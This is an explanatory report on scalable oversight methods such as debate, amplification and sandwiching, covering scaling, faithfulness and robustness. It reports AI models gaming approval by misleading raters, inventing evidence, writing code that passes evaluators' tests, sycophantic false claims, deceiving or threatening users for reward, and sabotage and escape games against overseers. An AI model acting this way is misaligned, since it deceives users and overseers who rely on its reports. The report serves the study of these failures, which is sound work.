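# Scalability, faithfulness and robustness in scalable oversight: what the properties mean, why they conflict, and how debate and amplification perform

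## What problem do these methods address, and how do they work?

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems on tasks where their outputs exceed what the overseer, a person or a weaker AI model, can judge unaided. A scalable oversight protocol sets out who says what to the overseer, in what order, and how the overseer reaches a verdict. The best-known protocols are debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling, which all date from 2018. Such a method should be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable method stays reliable and practical as tasks get harder and the AI gets stronger. A faithful method gives the verdicts a human would reach with enough time, information and reflection. A robust method still gives good verdicts when the overseer errs, when an AI tries to mislead, or when training rewards exploiting the overseer.

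The proposals respond to a weakness in the ordinary way of training AI models, which is to reward them for whatever people approve of.

### Training on approval

Many tasks have no score that a computer can work out. Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, but most people can tell a good one from a bad one when they see both. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method on that ability. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game-playing agent, and marked the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. It gives each clip a score $r$, and the scores imply a probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

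$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the human choices. Meanwhile, the agent learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to collect as much predicted reward as it can. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it a new behaviour such as a backflip.

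Developers later applied the same method to language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They mostly kept the pairwise comparisons because, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out, a person's rating of the same answer can change from day to day with their mood.

Later methods involve people less directly in training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, used no new human labels. A ready-made reward model scored every answer the model gave to 75,815 prompts. Other variants drop the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, or have a model improve its own answers using written principles (Constitutional AI). *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) points out that all these variants assume that human judgements, suitably aggregated, make a valid training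 signal. Handing the judging to an AI does not remove the difficulty. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expects cheap AI judges to be less accurate than expensive oversight, and typically weaker than the systems they oversee.

### Where approval and correctness come apart

Approval depends on how an output looks to the rater. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early robotics experiment in which people judged from a single camera angle whether a claw had grasped an object. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth, which they could do because they recognised the trick once they saw it. When trainers can't judge an output correctly, a wrong answer that looks right earns the same reward as a right one, and nobody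 notices.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on programming problems and on questions about passages of some 5,000 words. They trained two small language models on stand-ins for human approval, then had people judge the answers, allowing three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers to the reading questions that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators lacked time more than ability, since people without a time limit had supplied the correct answers to the reading questions. The experiment therefore used time limits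 to simulate a gap in competence. However, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts it as a fundamental limit that people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time.

A model can also stop reporting facts that it still represents internally. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied how often a shopping assistant claimed that a product had a feature the customer wanted. After training for user satisfaction, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the assistant had no information about the feature, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it had information that the feature was missing. Liang and colleagues compared these claims with the probabilities the model assigned internally, and concluded that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than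 confused about it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, put the mechanism into a formula. Let $g$ equal 1 when an answer shows some bad behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, and 0 when it does not. Let $r$ be the learned reward and $\beta$ the strength of the training pressure. For a given prompt, the ideal result of training changes the rate of the behaviour by

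$$\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\; e^{\beta r}\right)$$

where $Z$ is a positive constant and the covariance runs over the answers the model would have given before training. So the behaviour spreads exactly when it goes together with high reward. Truth enters the formula only through $r$. If raters favour agreement over accuracy, and the reward model picks that up, training amplifies the preference.

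### From costly checks to impossible ones

The term "scalable oversight" is usually referenced to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper considers a designer who knows the right objective, or at least has a way of evaluating it, but lacks the resources to do so often. The system may then extrapolate badly from the few checks it gets. For an office-cleaning robot, the paper's example, the real objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but training has to rely on a quicker measure, such as a check for visible dirt. A robot that hides the mess under the rug does well on the dirt check and badly on the real objective.

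*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to provide reliable supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. The definition includes cases where a model knows things its overseers do not, or is deliberately misleading them. This problem is harder than the 2016 version, in which a trustworthy check existed but was expensive, because there may be no one able to perform the check. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) includes both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate.

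Papers still define the problem differently. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) treats human preferences as a mathematical function that is hard for people to compute and easy for an AI. On this view, the problem includes how the AI learns the right function as well as how to certify its answers, and the literature has neglected the learning.

### Four protocols and one set of company records

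*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that makes the protocols easier to compare. An AI reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and says, for each law on a list, whether the company broke it. A human expert could check by reading everything, but that takes a great deal of expert time for a single training label. Suppose the AI answers that the company broke a waste disposal law. In ordinary approval training, a rater sees that answer, perhaps with a confidently worded memo attached, and has to guess whether it is correct.

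Researchers mainly use consultancy as a baseline for debate. One AI argues for one answer, quoting the records, while the judge questions it for a fixed number of rounds and then decides. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) assigned the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. They meant this to simulate the worst case of approval training, when the people giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. In a variant they call open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to argue for.

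*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AIs each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. In this example, one debater might show the judge an invoice from an unlicensed haulier, the other might produce a licence, and the first might point to its expiry date. The judge then needs to read only three pages instead of several hundred, provided that the debaters cannot forge what they reveal. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues present as an empirical matter. Training rewards the winner, and the trained AI can then answer directly without a debate.

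In amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from copies of an AI assistant. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the person splits the question into parts, gives them to the copies, and combines the replies. For example, the person might split "Did the company break the waste law?" into "What waste did it ship in March?" and "Who was licensed to carry it?" Those questions are split in the same way until each can be answered from a single page. Distillation then trains the assistant to give, in one step, the answer that the person and the copies reached together, and the improved assistant is used in the next round. At the start, the assistant answers at random and the person does all the work. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines replies, so the person doesn't have to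 take part every time.

Recursive reward modelling still trains a reward model on human ratings, but gives the person AI help with the rating. In the version described in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), developers first train assistants on narrower tasks that people can rate unaided, such as summarising a batch of invoices or checking a memo's quotations against the records. These assistants help a person rate the full legal analysis. The ratings train a reward model, which is then used to train the AI that reads the records. That AI can in turn help people rate something harder. Leike and colleagues class this as a form of amplification, but the assistants help to evaluate an answer, whereas in Christiano's version they help to construct one. The method assumes that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one. Leike and colleagues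 note that yes-or-no questions are an exception, but that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, so the AI reading the company records would have to give reasons with each verdict.

### What researchers have asked of such methods

Researchers share no single list of requirements. In 2017 Paul Christiano, a co-author of the debate and amplification papers, asked for alignment techniques that are secure, competitive and scalable. A secure technique works even under adversarial conditions. A competitive one produces AI as capable and efficient as any that developers could build without it, and a scalable one keeps working as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. Security is roughly what this report calls robustness. Competitiveness and Christiano's narrower sense of "scalable" both fall under scalability, which here means that a method stays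 affordable and keeps working as AI becomes more powerful. Christiano's list doesn't include faithfulness. He treated the gap between a training objective and what people really want as a separate research problem.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared proposals on four counts:

- Outer alignment: would people like a model that really pursued the training objective?
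- Inner alignment: will training produce a model that pursues it?
- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead afford the method without throwing the lead away?
- Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do the jobs people want advanced AI for?

Both kinds of competitiveness belong mostly with scalability. Outer alignment comes closest to faithfulness, since both concern whether training aims at the right thing. Inner alignment fits less well. It overlaps with robustness where a model learns to exploit its judge, but a model could end up pursuing a different goal even if its judge gave excellent verdicts throughout training, so better verdicts alone would not fix the problem.

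Leike and colleagues wanted their approach to be scalable, economical and pragmatic. The first two again match scalability. The third is a threshold for success. They accept that complete trust is impossible, and ask for enough trust to say confidently that new systems are more aligned than current ones.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) uses two standard conditions from work on interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Completeness means that an honest prover can defend a true claim, and soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does. Soundness is close to robustness against a misleading AI. Both conditions are defined in terms of a fixed division between true and false claims. They don't cover faithfulness, which is whether that division matches what a person would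 conclude on reflection, for instance about what counts as breaking the waste law.

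## What does it mean for an oversight method to scale?

Papers that call an oversight method scalable can mean that the human judgement it needs stays manageable as tasks get bigger, that its verdicts stay reliable as the gap in ability between the AI and the overseer grows, or that it takes few extra resources compared with training the same AI without it. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another, and most experiments so far have tested only reliability.

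### Human effort, reliability and extra cost

Amodei and colleagues were mainly concerned with human effort. They proposed studying the problem in a setting where an agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, but researchers score it on all of them. For example, they suggested showing the agent its reward on a random 10% of attempts at a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and seeing whether it learns nearly as fast as it would with full feedback.

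More capable AI also produces more work to check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automating the research can widen this gap by increasing the oversight needed, even if people check as much as before. Better monitoring tools can narrow it, though a company may still skip the checks to save time or money. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no published work on how people could keep up with so much material, for instance when AI systems write the code and run the experiments. However, some theorems about debate limit how much of a debate the judge must read.

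In *Scalable AI control*, Paul Christiano wants techniques that stay reliable, and preferably work better, as AI becomes more capable. His example of a technique that would fail as AI improves is a button the user presses to reward an AI for completing tasks. Like other training on approval, this would teach an AI that is expert at planning parties to produce plans that merely look good to the user. The AI may also deceive or threaten the user to get the button pressed. Christiano adds that AI can improve in different ways, so a technique can be scalable only with respect to a particular kind of progress. For example, an oversight method might work on an AI that knows far more chemistry than its overseer but fail on one that is far more persuasive.

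Extra cost matters because developers can choose to do without oversight. Leike and colleagues wanted aligned agents to be no more expensive and no less capable than others, so that nobody has a reason to build unaligned ones. Christiano's 2017 list of requirements includes a more exact condition, that the share of resources spent on alignment should fall towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. A fixed overhead meets this condition, but a permanent 10% surcharge does not. Christiano treats the condition as a target more than a necessity, and in *AI control on the cheap* he guesses that society could cope if aligned AI cost 10% more, or even twice as much. Lost performance is also a disadvantage. For example, an AI that learns to drive by copying people will brake as late as they do, however good the learning algorithm becomes.

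The same essay describes a way to make expensive oversight rare. On every attempt, the agent receives a cheap reward $R$. On a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of attempts, the overseer also works out a careful score $A$, and the agent receives an additional $(A-R)/\varepsilon$. The average reward is then the careful score:

$$R + \varepsilon \cdot \frac{A-R}{\varepsilon} = A$$

Suppose the office-cleaning robot hides the mess under the rug. A quick look gives it a reward of 1, and a careful inspection would give it 0. If the user inspects one attempt in 100, the robot gets 1 on the other 99 attempts and −99 on the inspected one, for an average of 0. Such rare, large penalties make learning erratic. Christiano suggests training a model to predict the careful score and using its predictions as the usual reward, so that the corrections are small.

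This saves human effort and money, but it doesn't help make the careful score correct. To be correct, the score has to capture everything the agent can infer about what people value. Christiano's preferred overseer would have several AI assistants, each as powerful as the agent, and might spend hours evaluating a decision the agent made in a minute. Whether that would be enough to make the score correct is a question of reliability.

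### Passing one test and failing another

In the company records example from the previous section, suppose the AI reads the whole file once and then answers whether the company broke the waste law. The table compares three ways of checking its answer, for a file of 100 pages and for one of 1,000.

| Way of checking | Pages a person reads | Extra work for AI | Effect of a more persuasive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
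| An expert reads the whole file and ignores the AI's memo | 100, then 1,000 | None | None |
| A rater reads only the AI's one-page memo | 1, then 1 | None | Worse verdicts |
| AI assistants compare every page with every other page, and a rater reads one page of findings | 1, then 1 | 4,950 comparisons, then 499,500 | None, if the assistants are honest and competent |

The expert is reliable, but she has to read more as the file gets longer. Reading the memo takes a minute or two whatever the file's length, but this is ordinary approval training and has the weakness that Wen and colleagues measured. The assistants limit the human's work to one page, but a file ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons, so oversight takes up a growing share of the computation.

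Now suppose the assistants could settle any case by reading 50 extra pages, however long the file. Oversight would then make up a third of all the AI reading for a 100-page file and less than 5% for a 1,000-page file, which is the pattern Christiano asks for. Nobody has published figures like these for a commercial AI system, and *Comprehension Audits* (October 2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

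### Sandwiching

To test reliability, researchers need to know the right answers, and they may have no way to find them on a task beyond every expert. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than most people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then use an oversight method to get reliable work out of the model, without help from experts or their writings. This puts them in roughly the position everyone would be in with a superhuman AI. At the end, the experts judge how well the non-experts did.

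Bowman and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2022, in a simplified form. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and multiple-choice questions with known answers replaced the experts. In the full design, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced it is reliable, and the experts then compare it with a model they have supervised themselves. If it falls short, the researchers revise the oversight method and start again. The aim is to find methods that work the first time, because with a superhuman AI there would be no experts to report a failure.

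The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Participants answered 100 questions with its help and another 100 without it. One group worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions up to professional level. The other group had five minutes for each question from QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words.

| Share of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
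| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, the average participant closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. Participants used the model only by chatting with it. They learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic, to ask for quotations they could look up, and to restart the chat and ask again when an answer seemed doubtful.

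They also became overconfident. Their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%. When the group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. An overseer who stopped checking at that point would have accepted a wrong answer more than one time in ten.

The experiment was small, with five participants per task, and some of its conditions favored the method. The researchers left out the best performer in each group, who had beaten the model without help. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which of their strategies worked, while a real overseer would have to judge that without an answer key. The method also did not reduce human effort, since an MMLU question took nearly 11 turns of conversation on average.

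The advantage of adding a person seems to depend on how accurate the model is. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two follow-up studies with highly accurate models. One gave people arguments for opposing answers, and the other gave them the model's guidance on how to research the question. Neither gave an overall advantage over simply consulting the model. The gains from 2022 came from an assistant that got about a third of the questions wrong on its own, which left people plenty of mistakes to catch.

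Researchers have since applied sandwiching to tasks other than multiple-choice questions. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts direct a model that writes software requirements, although they can't fully specify what they want or check the result. The measure of success is how close their results come to those of expert supervision.

Sandwiching experiments need experts who know more than the model, and these get harder to find as models improve. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with questions that cross so many specialisms that no single expert can give the right answer. An expert may still be able to rule out a wrong one. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but be certain that it isn't a heart problem. Such rejections are enough to estimate a model's accuracy. Suppose each question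 has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A wrong answer from the model will then match the rejected option a third of the time. So if the model picks the rejected option on 5% of questions, it is wrong on about 15%. The estimate relies on the experts' rejections being correct and not favouring particular wrong options.

Another solution is to use a weaker AI model as the judge and choose tasks that a computer can mark. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, but found that most available tests were either too easy for current models or had unreliable answer keys. They settled on competitive programming and a set of abstract grid puzzles.

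### How success changes as the gap widens

A sandwiching experiment usually measures success at one gap between overseer and AI. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure the trend. They had 14 language models play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other side, the overseer, tries to stop it. Each model played both roles and received a separate Elo rating for each. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two of them gives the chance of winning. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

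$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give each side an even chance, and a lead of 400 points gives the stronger side about 91%.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, $g$. For that they used its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected a line with a flat stretch at each end:

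$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

A model with general ability below $g_1$ is too weak to play the game properly, and one above $g_2$ already plays as well as anyone can. Between those levels, each extra point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points of skill at the game. Programs that the models wrote for a simple counting game with a known perfect strategy showed all three stages.

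For oversight, the important comparison is between the overseer's slope and its opponent's. If the overseer's is steeper, oversight gets easier as both sides improve. The four games gave different patterns:

| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate before a weaker judge | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden enemy | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
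| Finding sabotage in a computer program | Both sides improve, saboteurs faster | 10.0% |
| A simulated attempt by an AI to escape its developer | Overseers improve, escaping AIs stay level | 9.4% |

The success rates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees one that is stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Adding steps makes each one easier but also creates another chance to fail. When both slopes equal 1, the probability that all $n$ steps succeed is

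$$p(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(\Delta/n - a)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final AI, and $a$ is the overseer's advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability. For example, take a gap of 800 points and an advantage of 400. A single step succeeds 9% of the time, two steps 25% and four steps 33%, and after that further steps make things slightly worse. If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, one step is best and nesting doesn't help at all. So nesting can only build on an advantage that the oversight method already provides.

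Debate's estimated 51.7% at this gap is barely above the 50% a judge would score by tossing a coin. The results for the other three games are much lower, but a random player almost never wins those games.

All four estimates also extrapolate beyond the data. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so the researchers could not observe a gap of 400. They extended the fitted lines and assumed that neither side's skill would level off. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, well behind the models of late 2026.

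The steep slope in the sabotage game reflects programming skill more than skill at hiding things, because stronger models wrote more sabotage that worked, but their working sabotage was no better at getting past reviewers. The debaters' line is flat partly because the format has two debaters argue against each other. In every game the models misbehaved because a prompt told them to, so a model that had learned to deceive through training might follow a different curve.

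### Whether honesty pays

Debate experiments usually report how often the judge reaches the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is the wrong measure for comparing protocols. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer for more than 90% of a sample of school maths problems, so a judge using OpenTrust would be very accurate on these problems. But OpenTrust would provide no oversight, because the judge would also believe an AI that lied.

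Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth. The researchers run the protocol once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Each time, they record the probability that the judge gives to the answer the AI defended. The score is

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

If the judge believes an honest AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. Under OpenTrust both equal 1, so the difference is zero, and training on the judge's verdicts would reward lying as much as honesty.

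Elasky and colleagues give another reason to distrust plain accuracy. The best program-writing model in their experiment solved about 74% of the problems unaided, so a judge who approved all its answers would be about 74% accurate without detecting a single mistake. They therefore used a measure that gives equal weight to how well the judge evaluates correct and incorrect answers.

When both debaters are the same model and speak simultaneously, the judge sees the same debate whichever side the AI under test is on. The agent score difference then carries the same information as the judge's own score. But the agent score difference also works for other protocols, so researchers can use it to compare them with debate.

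Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school maths questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and the stronger models that argued before it sometimes had a calculator. The researchers used a version of the measure based on squared errors, which has a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format. Judging without any arguments scored 1.24, and judging after a single argument for one side, a rough model of approval training, scored 1.23. Consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37, which suggests that questioning a consultant makes the judge easier to mislead.

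Debate scored highest, but it beat a judge working alone by less than 0.2. Most of its score came from what the judge already knew about school maths. The choice of baseline matters a lot, because debate beat consultancy by a large margin, but consultancy scored far lower than a judge working alone.

One study tested whether debate would keep rewarding honesty as AI improves. It compared the agent score difference, which measures the advantage of honesty over deception, with a measure of each AI's ability, the score it could expect if it leaned towards the more rewarding side. The two rose together in all four debate formats, while the trends for consultancy were mixed. This is weaker evidence that debate scales than it appears, because both measures depend on the judge's probabilities in debate, and once the judge favours the truth, greater confidence raises both. A rating of the debaters'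 ability from another source would make a better test.

An average score can also hide cases where an AI benefits from lying. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work examine a protocol's worst scores, since one piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge might be enough to let an AI copy itself beyond its developer's control.

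## What does it mean for an oversight method to be faithful?

The experiments described so far compared the judge's verdict with an answer key. Many tasks that call for oversight have no answer key, because working out what would count as a good answer is part of the task. *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a 2019 talk by Ought, an organisation that ran oversight experiments with people, gives the example of someone deciding whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. The right answer depends on medical facts and on that person's preferences.

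To test whether a method is faithful, researchers need a way to specify the verdict the human would reach on reflection, but every one they have proposed has problems.

### Whose verdict, and after how much thought?

The easiest verdict to obtain is a person's first impression of an answer. Suppose one AI advises against the eye surgery because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, and another recommends it because it will pay for itself within ten years. Most people couldn't choose between these on the spot, and the results of the decision might take years to show. First impressions also depend on things other than the answer. *Confirmation bias* points out that even trained judges may assume an AI is competent because someone is paying them to evaluate it. Ordinary approval training already rewards answers that win quick approval, which is how the models in Wen and colleagues'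 experiment learned to mislead.

An expert's verdict is better informed, which is why sandwiching experiments use it as the standard. But experts disagree. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that current protocols assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. Its counterexample is judging how relevant a certain experiment is to whether a new AI is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). Specialists could disagree about this, and a mistake would undermine any safety assessment that relied on the experiment. Expertise also covers only part of some questions. For example, an eye surgeon knows the complication rates but not how much a particular patient minds wearing glasses.

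In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (2018) tries to define ideal reflection directly. He imagines a person, Hugh, with a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. Christiano calls this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and considered it the best precise definition he knew of "a human's enlightened judgment". Amplification is a way of approximating HCH.

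HCH only works if Hugh does some of the thinking. If he passes every question on unchanged, so does every copy, and nobody answers. But suppose he is asked whether White can win from some chess position. He can ask his copies, for each move White could make, whether White wins from there, and answer yes if any of them says yes. The copies do the same for the later positions until they reach checkmates, which they can recognise. The answers they pass back are then all correct, even if Hugh is a poor chess player.

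A commenter on Christiano's post asked what a limited version could do, with ten levels of copies who each think for one day and ask ten questions. That adds up to about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years. Christiano guessed that it could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, though he added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter doubted it, because one day isn't enough for anyone to become fluent in calculus.

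In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano gives a related definition in mathematical form. Let $J$ be a function that answers questions, and let $R[J]$ be the answers Hugh gives after a few days of work on each question with $J$ available to consult. Then $J$ represents his considered judgement if

$$J = R[J]$$

In other words, further reflection leaves the answers as they are. At least one such $J$ always exists if answers can be partly random, but there may be several, and some may be terrible. Christiano's example is an answer V that makes anyone who reads it give V as their own answer. A $J$ that always returns V satisfies the equation. He thinks this extreme case is unlikely but accepts that bad solutions have to be ruled out somehow. One way is to let Hugh ask only questions simpler than the one he is answering.

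The result also depends on who is reflecting. A four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would be no better than her first reaction, because she wouldn't think to ask how to approach the question. Christiano hopes that there is a threshold beyond which this kind of reflection can correct itself, and that an adult with a few days to think is past it. If there is no such threshold, the four-year-old's failure suggests that adults would fail too. Reflection also can't supply missing facts. If Hugh were asked for the exact weight of Mars, the best he could do might be to propose a measurement.

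A deeper difficulty is that what someone "would value on reflection" may depend on which process of reflection one picks. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this problem on the view that values have no independent truth. Suppose an altruist learns that a certain novel would turn her into an egoist, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. She might call the change brainwashing beforehand, but she would call it insight afterwards, and on this view no independent fact settles whether proper reflection includes reading the novel. If the novel had instead persuaded her that two plus two is five, she would be wrong. Similarly, any sensible process should give the same answer about whether a waste haulier had a licence, but different processes might give different answers about whether a minor breach of the waste law matters.

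Theorists have mostly avoided this difficulty by simplifying. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct, so a hasty judgement counts for as much as a considered one. In their own model, every statement is true or false independently of the human, who may make mistakes in checking it. The model leaves out statements that have no definite truth value, which may include many about values.

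### Steering a judge with true statements

A debate can end in the right verdict and still leave the judge with other beliefs that one of the debaters chose. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, in which the judge correctly decides that it is. But the debater arguing that the bridge is unsafe could pick evidence that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance. The judge would then also form an opinion about the cause of the damage, which the debate was not about.

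In their model, a debater tries both to win and to convey something about a hidden fact $Q$, such as the cause of the damage. They measure what it conveys by the mutual information

$$I(Q;\ \text{what the judge sees} \mid \text{the question})$$

This is the number of bits by which the debate reduces uncertainty about $Q$ for someone who already knows the question. It is zero if the debate would look the same, on average, whatever the truth about $Q$.

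Holland and colleagues apply the model to debate with cross-examination, in which the debaters argue about the result of a long computation. Some steps require human judgement, which can vary between occasions. At each step, debater A states the probability that the step's result is 1 rather than 0, and a random draw with that probability sets the result. Debater B makes its own estimate and can stop the debate if A's differs too much. The judge then checks that one step by sampling. If B never objects, the result of the last step is the verdict.

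Because both debaters estimate from samples, B has to tolerate small differences, and A can exploit this. A adds a small amount $\Delta$ to every estimate if the hidden fact is true, and subtracts $\Delta$ if it is false. How much B tolerates depends on a number $d$, which is at least 150 and grows with the sensitivity of the final result to errors along the way. Holland and colleagues prove that if $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$, A's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation really gives the result A claims. Meanwhile, the information about $Q$ grows at least in proportion to

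$$h \cdot \min\{1,\ \Delta^2 T\}$$

where $h$ is the initial uncertainty about $Q$ and $T$ is the number of steps. The theorem assumes that no step is nearly certain to come out one way. Each step gives away almost nothing, but over a long debate the information adds up.

The effect builds up slowly in this model. With $d$ at its minimum of 150, a bias is certain to go unpenalized only if it is smaller than 1 in 2,400, and $\Delta^2 T$ then reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. A debater using ordinary language can choose much more freely what to mention, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

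Another of their examples involves no inaccuracy. An AI has to find one marked entry in a list, and any marked entry is a correct answer. Three quarters of the marked entries are in one half of the list, and the hidden fact is which half. The AI's answer is evidence about this fact, because an AI that searches at random is three times as likely to find an entry in the half with more of them. An AI that already knows the fact can make the evidence stronger by choosing where to search.

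These results show that a debater can use a debate to convey accurate information other than its case, but not that it can give the judge a false belief. Holland and colleagues suggest a variant that would measure how close the judge's beliefs come to those the debater wants.

As a partial remedy, they also propose letting B object when A's estimates over the last $W$ steps are too high or too low on average. A debater with a steady bias of $1/(d\sqrt{W})$ or more then wins at most 1 time in 150, while an unbiased debater defending a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. With $d = 150$ and $W = 10{,}000$, this catches biases down to 1 in 15,000. But the judge has to do more work, and the guarantee covers only this way of leaking information. A debater could presumably avoid detection by varying the direction of its bias.

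Zero-knowledge protocols, which Hammond and Adam-Day adapt for neural networks, go much further. The verifier learns only whether a claim is true, in the sense that the verifier could have produced similar messages without the prover's help. Standard debate doesn't have this property. A judge with such a protocol would be safe from hints about the bridge's maintenance, but wouldn't learn why the bridge was unsafe, and so would have little to reflect on.

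### Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read it. This written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Faithfulness in this sense is separate from whether a verdict matches what humans would conclude on reflection. A model may show the bad reasoning that led it to a wrong answer, or attach a sound argument to an answer it reached in some other way.

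*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contrasts faithfulness with monitorability. A behaviour is monitorable if a monitor, usually another AI model, can detect it from the reasoning or the answer more accurately than a simple baseline. One of the paper's experiments shows why a monitor's success does not establish that the reasoning is faithful.

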